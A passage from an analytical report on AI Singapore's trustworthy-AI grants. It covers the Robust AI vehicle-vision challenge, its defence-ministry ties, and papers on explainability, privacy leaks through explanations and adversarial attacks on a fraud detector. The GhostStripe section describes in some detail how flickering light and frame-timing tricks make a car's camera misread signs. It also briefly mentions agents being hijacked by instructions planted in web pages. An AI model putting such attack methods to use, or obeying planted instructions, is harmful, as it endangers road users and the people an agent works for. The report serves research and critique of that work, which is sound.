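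Rui Tan of NTU leads a project on moving target defence, in which an autonomous vehicle keeps changing the neural networks it uses. According to AI Singapore's *Holistic Moving Target Defence for Autonomous Driving Perception*, most defences assume that the attacker does not know about them, and fail once the attacker finds out. Tan's team wants to replace the networks faster than anyone can study them. Singapore Institute of Technology's *Holistic Moving Target Defence for Autonomous Driving (stage 1a)* describes the two main methods the team is considering. One uses a hypernetwork, which generates the settings of other networks. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a network each time it runs. Tan and others had already published on moving target defence for cameras in 2019, according to an NTU project page.

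Shuzhi Sam Ge of NUS leads a team that combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft stable. According to AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, the team plans to develop a network that adjusts its own behaviour while under attack. It also plans to develop new attacks across several types of sensor and better ways to measure robustness.

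Liu Yang of NTU, who also leads TrustFUL, heads a team that believes vision systems fail because developers train them on a limited set of scenes. AI Singapore's *Towards Building Unified Autonomous Vehicle Scene Representation for Physical AV Adversarial Attacks* describes a model of everything around a vehicle from which the researchers can generate new scenes, varying the weather, light and moving objects together. They plan to use these scenes to find attacks and then train defences that compare several cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser. An attacker would then have to fool different sensors at once. The team set aside its third year for field tests.

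The most detailed paper to acknowledge a Robust AI award, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), demonstrates an attack that uses a flickering light to make a car's camera misread traffic signs. Tan is a co-author, and the paper cites award number AISG2-GC-2023-006.

The attack, GhostStripe, exploits cheap camera sensors, which record an image one row at a time. If a coloured light flickers quickly enough, only some rows record it, so the picture has coloured stripes. A person looking at the sign sees steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye. The attacker calculates which stripes will make the network misclassify the sign and sets the flicker pattern to produce them.

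A car that read the sign differently in each frame might detect a fault and stop safely, so Guo and colleagues had to keep the stripes in the same place on the sign from frame to frame. If a camera starts a new frame every 33 milliseconds but takes 30 to record it, a 30-millisecond pattern repeated without a break falls three milliseconds further out of step with each frame, and the stripes move across the picture. Adding a three-millisecond pause to each repetition holds them still. The sign also grows in the picture as the car approaches, so the researchers tracked the car and stretched the pattern to match.

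They built two versions and tested them outdoors and in a laboratory, using a camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system. The first version makes the car misread the sign without requiring access to the car, but the attacker cannot choose what the car reads instead. It succeeded up to 94% of the time outdoors. The second version requires the attacker to clip a sensor to the camera's power wire. The sensor detects exactly when each frame starts, which lets the attacker choose what the car sees. This version succeeded up to 97% of the time.

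These are the attack's best results, from one camera model. The attacker also needs the camera's specifications and a copy of the sign-reading network, and can fool only one car at a time. Still, a car that misreads a sign in 94% of frames reads it correctly in at most 6%, far below the 72% in the earlier example. Even a system that is right in 72% of frames could be wrong in every frame during the second when it has to brake, and a target for average accuracy would not reveal this.

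Moving target defence could help here, because the attacker's copy of the network would soon be out of date. A simpler remedy might be a camera with a sensor that records every row at once, which costs more but does not produce the stripes. The challenge called for ideas that use AI, so it gave teams little reason to look for hardware fixes.

Tan's project has also produced a defence. In *Adversarially Trained Dynamic Ensemble*, Mo, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained a pool of networks on attacked images to label the pixels of road scenes. For each new image, the system uses the most confident network. The researchers reported that this significantly improved robustness against both altered pixels and conspicuous patches while performance on normal images stayed high, though the abstract gives no figures. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

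Mo and colleagues ran these tests on public image collections, not on a moving vehicle, so the results do not show whether the system meets a target for physical attacks. The selection rule may also be vulnerable, because attacks can make a network confidently wrong, and the system might then choose that network.

Published results from the other two teams are harder to connect to the award. Liangli Zhen, a co-investigator on Ge's team, co-wrote *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), but it is unclear whether the award paid for it. In an A*STAR presentation, *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, Zhang (2025) described a platform for testing the robustness of autonomous vehicles, with at least 19 attacks, 13 defences and 14 models. One attack uses a fake pedestrian to make a car brake on a bridge. Zhang said that the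 defence ministry organised the work and that it included physical tests at a national centre. The platform closely matches the challenge, and A*STAR researchers belong to two of the three teams, but Zhang did not name the challenge or give recovery rates.

### The second-stage decision

AI Singapore announced S$20 million for the five teams, with up to S$4 million for each of the three vision teams and S$8 million for the two materials teams. Partners share each team's money. For example, the Singapore Institute of Technology receives S$1.3 million, about a third of the award to Tan's team.

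AI Singapore had promised further money to one finalist in the health challenge, but it made no such promise in 2022. A final evaluation near the end of the first stage was to determine whether any team received up to S$5 million more to adapt its work with government agencies. A team that succeeded in both stages could receive S$9 million over five years.

The three-year period that began in July 2023 ended in mid-2026. AI Singapore now lists the challenge among its past ones, and its challenge pages report neither a second-stage award nor any team's score against the 80% target. The evaluation may have run late, or AI Singapore may have funded no team for the second stage. The work may also have continued inside the defence agencies, which have less reason to announce it.

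### The materials teams

The materials challenge concerned inverse design, in which researchers start from the properties they want and search for a material that has them. AI Singapore's *AI for Materials Discovery Grand Challenge* called for work on alloys and composites. AI Singapore planned for three teams but chose two.

Bo An of NTU, who also held the 2019 grant on adversarial machine learning, leads MATAI. The project combines a materials database, a model that predicts materials' properties and a tool that proposes new materials. Ivor Tsang of A*STAR leads MIDGAI, which uses generative AI and expert knowledge to design lightweight alloys and composites where data are scarce. Neither project is about trustworthy AI. Making and testing a material would normally reveal a wrong prediction, and the challenge included money for prototypes and experiments.

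### The defence partnership

The Robust AI challenge is large enough to change any estimate of AI Singapore's support for trustworthy AI. The eight teams across the three challenges could receive S$35 million in the first stage, including S$12 million, or 34%, for the vision teams. Adding Explainable AI as a Service, which counts as trustworthy AI based on its title, would raise the share to 49%. The S$12 million is more than the combined value of TrustFUL and the digital-footprints project, the two largest trust-related research grants with known amounts.

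AI Singapore wrote the 2022 targets jointly with two defence bodies: a technology directorate of the Ministry of Defence and DSO National Laboratories. DSO also advises the teams, and the paper by Guo and colleagues lists it as a funder alongside the NRF. Tan's team expected to test and deploy its defences on DSO's autonomous vehicle, according to Singapore Institute of Technology's *Shaping the Future of Robust Autonomous Vehicles with SIT*.

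Heng (2023), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Heng Chee How*, said that the grand challenge was the ministry's first with AI Singapore. He illustrated the vision problem with a passenger whose car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But he also said that the army would use unmanned ground vehicles to carry supplies, and he gave a lighter, tougher drone as an example of what new materials could be used for. AI Singapore described the expected results as "dual-use", meaning both industry and the armed forces could apply them.

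This is still robustness research even when it has military uses. A defence that stops a bus from misreading a sign would also work on an army lorry, and would make people near either vehicle safer. The GhostStripe paper is public, so carmakers can learn from it.

The case is weaker if trustworthy AI also means AI that the public can hold to account. The 80% target measures whether a system works for its operator under attack, not what the operator uses it for. If a military vehicle resists interference, anyone it threatens will find it harder to stop. The teams must deliver both defences and attack techniques. Researchers need realistic attacks to test a defence, but an armed force could use the same techniques against other people's vehicles.

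## What the explainability, security and privacy projects published

Award numbers confirm the link to a grant for only two of the five best-known papers from four trust-related projects of 2018 and 2019. For the other three, the only evidence of a link is AI Singapore's own web pages or the researchers' names, and one of those papers describes work finished before the grant began.

### From image features to words

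Wynne Hsu's project at NUS set out to explain how neural networks classify medical images. AI Singapore says the project aimed to justify each decision in words and, separately, to estimate the model's confidence in it. The project's two main papers deal only with justification, and the researchers tested their methods on photographs of birds, flowers, animals and people, not on medical scans.

Both papers are about convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by passing many small filters over them. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones may respond to a beak or a wing. *FLEX* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2019) presents a system that generates a sentence explaining why such a network assigned a label to an image.

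A sentence can describe a bird correctly and still give the wrong reason for the network's decision. People recognise a cardinal by its black cheek patch. In one photograph, covering the patch reduced the network's confidence from 0.96 to 0.77, while covering the crown reduced it to 0.67. The network was relying more on the crown, so an explanation that mentioned only the cheek patch would have been misleading.

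FLEX works in three steps:

1. It finds the filters that mattered. For each filter, it calculates how strongly the score for the chosen label depends on the filter's output, and keeps the smallest set that makes up 80% of the total.
2. It gives each of these features a word. The score for a pairing is 2 × (times the word and feature occur together) ÷ (times the word occurs + times the feature occurs), so a word and a feature that always appear together score 1.
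3. A second network, trained on human descriptions of the images, writes the sentence. Its training rewards it for using words connected to the decision.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers used a heat map to find the part of the image that most influenced the decision. They then took the words a person had used to describe that part and calculated the share that also appeared in the explanation. A separate score, BLEU-4, measures how closely the explanation's wording resembles human sentences.

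| Test | FLEX | Better of two earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, birds | 17.85 | 15.67 |
| Faithfulness, human activities | 16.11 | 13.92 |
| BLEU-4, birds | 30.16 | 28.43 |
| BLEU-4, human activities | 19.11 | 19.88 |

FLEX was slightly more faithful than its rivals on both datasets. If the faithfulness scores are percentages, as the formula implies, its explanations still left out more than four-fifths of the relevant words. The test also somewhat favours FLEX, because FLEX and the heat maps identify important features in much the same way. The training rewards words from human descriptions of the image and its class as well as words for what the network used, which could make the explanations closer to what a person would say.

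The researchers also looked at images the network had misclassified. In 70.5% of them, every feature FLEX mentioned belonged to both the correct species and the wrongly chosen one, which gives a plausible reason for the confusion. But a vague explanation could pass this test easily, since many species share features such as black wings.

FLEX acknowledges only one grant, R-252-000-A19-490, and does not name AI Singapore, but AI Singapore lists the paper as a result of Hsu's award, AISG-RP-2018-008. The number in the paper may be the university's internal code for the same funding, so the link is likely but not certain.

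### Concepts inside the network

In *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) built the explanation into the network that makes the decision, whereas FLEX explains another network's decision afterwards. They took phrases such as "orange beak" from written descriptions of the training images and kept the 20 most distinctive for each class, which gave 398 phrases for 200 bird species. They then added a layer with one filter for each phrase.

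The network learns by reducing a total error

L = L_A + λ(L_u + L_m)

L_A is the classification error. L_u rises when a filter responds to an image whose description lacks the filter's phrase. L_m separates features that usually appear together. Most birds with red legs in the training set also had a white patch, and without L_m the "red leg" filter responded to the patch. The researchers set λ, the weight on the two concept terms, to 0.4.

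To classify an image, the network scores each species by multiplying the strength of each concept by a learned weight for that species and adding up the results. These products show how much each concept contributed to the answer. For one painted bunting, "green and yellow wing" contributed 61% of the decision and "blue head" contributed 36%.

The researchers calculate these percentages from the contributions with a function called softmax, which exaggerates differences. Contributions of 3 and 1 are 75% and 25% of their total, but softmax turns them into 88% and 12%. The order of the concepts is right, but a user could easily overestimate how much the top one mattered.

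On the bird dataset, the network was 80.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the same design without the concept training and 75.3% for the best earlier interpretable network. With a more powerful base network it reached 86.8%, just below the 87.3–89.4% of three specialised systems that offer no such explanations. Concept training therefore improved accuracy, although AI Singapore's summary of the project starts from "a clear trade-off" between performance and explainability. Part of the gain probably came from the extra information in the written descriptions. Accuracy was still 78.9% when the researchers used descriptions of only five images per species.

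The filters matched the right feature in 84% of checks. In a user study, 20 volunteers ranked four networks by how clearly their filters picked out a body part, and the new network had the best average rank, 1.88 out of 4. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the network's mistakes or decide when to trust it.

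This paper cites Hsu's award number and a grand challenge number, AISG-GC-2019-001. The second number is probably for Hsu's grant from the health challenge, so two AI Singapore grants seem to have funded the work.

AI Singapore rates the project at technology readiness level 4, "validated in lab". The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real use. Level 5 would require tests in realistic conditions, such as on routine hospital scans. AI Singapore also describes a later framework that uses explanations to find gaps in a set of medical images and adds new images to fill them, but it gives no figures for this framework.

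Both methods belong to an older generation of AI, in which a network chose one label from a fixed list. The problem that FLEX addressed remains in large language models. They can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the answer.

### A simpler copy of a complicated model

Sun Jun's project at SMU explained complicated models by building simpler copies of them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied this to recurrent neural networks in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*. Such a network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a long list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word.

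The researchers sorted these hidden states into a few clusters, so that a sentence became a short sequence of cluster labels. They used many such sequences to build a probabilistic automaton, a diagram of states with a probability on each move between them. They kept the diagram small by merging states that led to similar sequences. The user chooses how closely the automaton must match the network, and the program adds clusters until it does.

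One example is a film review that, without its common words, reads "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, the first three words fall in cluster 1 and the rest, starting with "fine", fall in cluster 0. The automaton ends with an 85% probability that the review is positive. A reader can see from the diagram where the network's assessment of the review changed, but not what the clusters mean.

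The researchers measured fidelity, the share of test sentences for which the automaton and the network give the same label. Fidelity averaged 89% and 96% on two sets of film reviews, compared with 64% and 62% for an earlier method that recorded only the most common moves. But some of the closest copies were too complex to read as explanations. The automaton for the second set had five states with two clusters and 1,505 with ten.

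AI Singapore says the project aimed for explanations suited to "the limited bandwidth of humans". Dong and colleagues tested the automata as a way to detect texts altered in adversarial attacks, but did not test them on people. An altered text usually only just crosses the boundary between two labels, so the automaton tends to give it less decisive probabilities.

The detection score was about 0.85 for the first set of reviews and 0.93 for the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version with only two clusters, which is the easiest to read, scored between 0.57 and 0.77. All the altered texts came from one attack method, and the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

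The paper cites award AISG-RP-2019-012, which confirms its link to the project, but it also credits several Chinese programmes and a Singapore corporate laboratory. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have since largely replaced recurrent networks for text. The method would need substantial changes to work on transformers, because they do not pass a single hidden state from word to word.

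### Explanations that reveal private data

PAT-AI, the NUS project on transparency and privacy, aimed to design explanations that resist leaks. AI Singapore's *PAT-AI* lists Yair Zick and Reza Shokri as its leaders but includes no publications. The closest match is *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019). Both leaders co-wrote it and it covers the same subject, so it is probably linked to the project, though an award number would be stronger evidence.

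The paper studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. The researchers used equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

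Many explanations give each feature of a record a score for how much it influenced the model's decision. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary, the line between one label and another, away from the records it learned from. Small changes to those records therefore have little effect on the decision, and the scores are small. Records the model has not seen are more often near the boundary, where the scores are larger and more varied. An attacker can use this difference to help infer whether a record was used in training, without knowing its correct label.

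The attack did better than guessing on shopping records and on hospital stays in Texas, but failed on two image datasets and on two datasets with few features. Overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns, explains only part of this difference. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% accurate on new data, a sign of heavy overfitting. One of the image models had a wider gap, with 97% accuracy on training data and 29% on new data, but the attack still failed on it, apparently because the influence numbers varied too much from image to image.

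The explanations also gave attackers nothing more when they already had the model's error on each record. Explanations are more dangerous when a company publishes them but hides its model's probabilities, because the company may believe it has limited what outsiders can learn.

One method of explanation leaks training data much more directly, because it justifies a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker could recover almost the whole training set for some kinds of data, and that records from minority groups were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence.

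LIME and SmoothGrad, which explain a decision by testing many slightly altered copies of the input, did not seem to reveal whether a particular record was in the model's training data. The researchers conjectured that this is true of all methods of this kind. They did not regard this as a clear success, because the altered copies may be so unlike real data that the explanations are of little use for understanding the model.

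Later work has overturned the conjecture for LIME. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites attacks that exploit differences between LIME's explanations for training records and its explanations for other records. The broader finding has held up. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, calls the work of Shokri and colleagues "seminal" and describes similar attacks on other kinds of explanation. *Explanations Leak* (2026) singles out counterfactual explanations because they often reveal where the decision boundary lies. These explanations describe what would have had to be different for a person to get another result.

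*SoK* (2026), a later survey of privacy attacks through explanations, reports that a simple model built to imitate a complicated one can be more vulnerable to membership inference than the original. This matters for Sun Jun's approach because Dong and colleagues' automata are imitations of this kind, learned from the training data. Nobody appears to have tested the automata for leaks, so it is unknown whether they have this weakness.

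Protecting privacy can also make explanations worse, so PAT-AI was right to treat explainability and privacy as one problem. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record by adding random noise, usually during training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* reports a study in which explanations of models trained this way became much less faithful. If a company adds the noise to the explanations instead, the same person may get a different explanation each time they ask.

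### Checking that a model has forgotten

The most thorough way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain it without their records, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning, the subject of the NUS project on digital footprints, is meant to achieve nearly the same result with less computation. The project's NUS page lists no papers or results, and the grant runs until March 2029.

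Membership inference offers one way to check removal, the project's other task. If an attacker can still tell that a deleted record was in the training data, the removal has failed. But a failed attack does not prove that the removal worked. The attack that Shokri and colleagues tried on image models failed even though no data had been removed from those models, so an auditor who relied on it alone could approve a model that still held the data.

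### Fraud detection under attack

AI Singapore's account of Bo An's project at NTU features a study of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. Some Taobao sellers pay for fake purchases to make their goods look popular, and the platform uses a neural network to detect these purchases. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues showed that small changes to a buyer's recorded activity could hide many of them. They then retrained the network on a mixture of ordinary and altered records.

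AI Singapore says that under attack "only 20% of malicious activity was successfully detected", down from 90%, and that retraining brought precision above 85.9%. This seems to compare the detection rate (recall), which is the share of all fraud that the system catches, with precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct.

An attack can reduce recall much more than precision. Suppose there are 100 fake purchases among 3,100, roughly the proportion in the Taobao test data, and the system flags 100 purchases, 90 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 90%. If attackers then hide 50 of those 90 fakes, the system flags 40 fakes and 10 honest purchases. Precision falls to 80% and recall to 40%.

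In the paper, however, all three figures are average precision, which summarises precision across every level of recall. They can therefore be compared with each other:

| Average precision | No attack | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 89.2% | 20.5% |
| Retrained detector | 89.0% | 85.9% |

Calling the 20% a detection rate is a mistake. The paper reports the attacks' success rates separately. The most effective attack got 98.7% of fake purchases past the original detector when the buyer had no recorded activity, and 71% when the buyer had some. About two-thirds of the fraud involved buyers with no recorded activity, so the detection rate under that attack was probably closer to 10% than 20%.

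The retraining result is impressive because the retrained model lost almost no accuracy on ordinary data and resisted stronger attacks than those used in the retraining. But the researchers limited how much an attacker could change, and they ran every attack themselves. A seller who made larger changes or found a new method might succeed more often.

AI Singapore's grant almost certainly did not fund this study, so the study is better evidence of Bo An's strength as an applicant than of what the grant produced. Bo An won the grant in October 2019, five months after the paper appeared, and Taobao had been using the retraining method since its shopping festival in November 2018. The paper's acknowledgements list "MOE, NRF, and NTU" without an award number, and the NRF funds much besides AI Singapore.

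A later paper from 2021, which AI Singapore describes as part of the project, studies where to place a limited number of guards in a city or transport network. The researchers trained an algorithm to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the defender nor the attacker can gain by switching alone. AI Singapore says the algorithm handled larger networks and found better solutions than earlier ones. The paper is about using AI to protect a city rather than making AI itself more secure, but a count of titles would still include it as work on trustworthy AI.

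The attacks have also changed since 2019. The Taobao detector took a table of numbers and returned a score. An AI agent reads web pages and documents and acts on them, so an attacker can plant instructions there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such instructions can hijack an agent's plans, and that the agent's access to other software gives attackers more ways in and makes the consequences worse. It recommends that developers keep testing agents as their abilities grow. Retraining on known attacks could be part of that, but the Taobao result is little evidence of how well it would work for agents.

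### Language models, agents and PhD fellows

None of the five papers is about large language models or agents. They date from 2019 to 2021, before such systems were widely used. The 2025 joint call was the first with a theme on agents, and its projects have had less than a year to publish.

Newer papers that acknowledge AI Singapore also include work by its PhD fellows. AI Singapore (2023) presents the fellowships separately from its research calls, and fellows' papers usually cite a number containing "PhD" where a project's would have "RP". A fellowship pays for a student's training, and the student and supervisor largely choose the topic. A fellow's paper on the safety of language models would therefore show that AI Singapore supports people who do such work, but not that it had asked for the work in a grant call or that a panel had chosen the work over other proposals.
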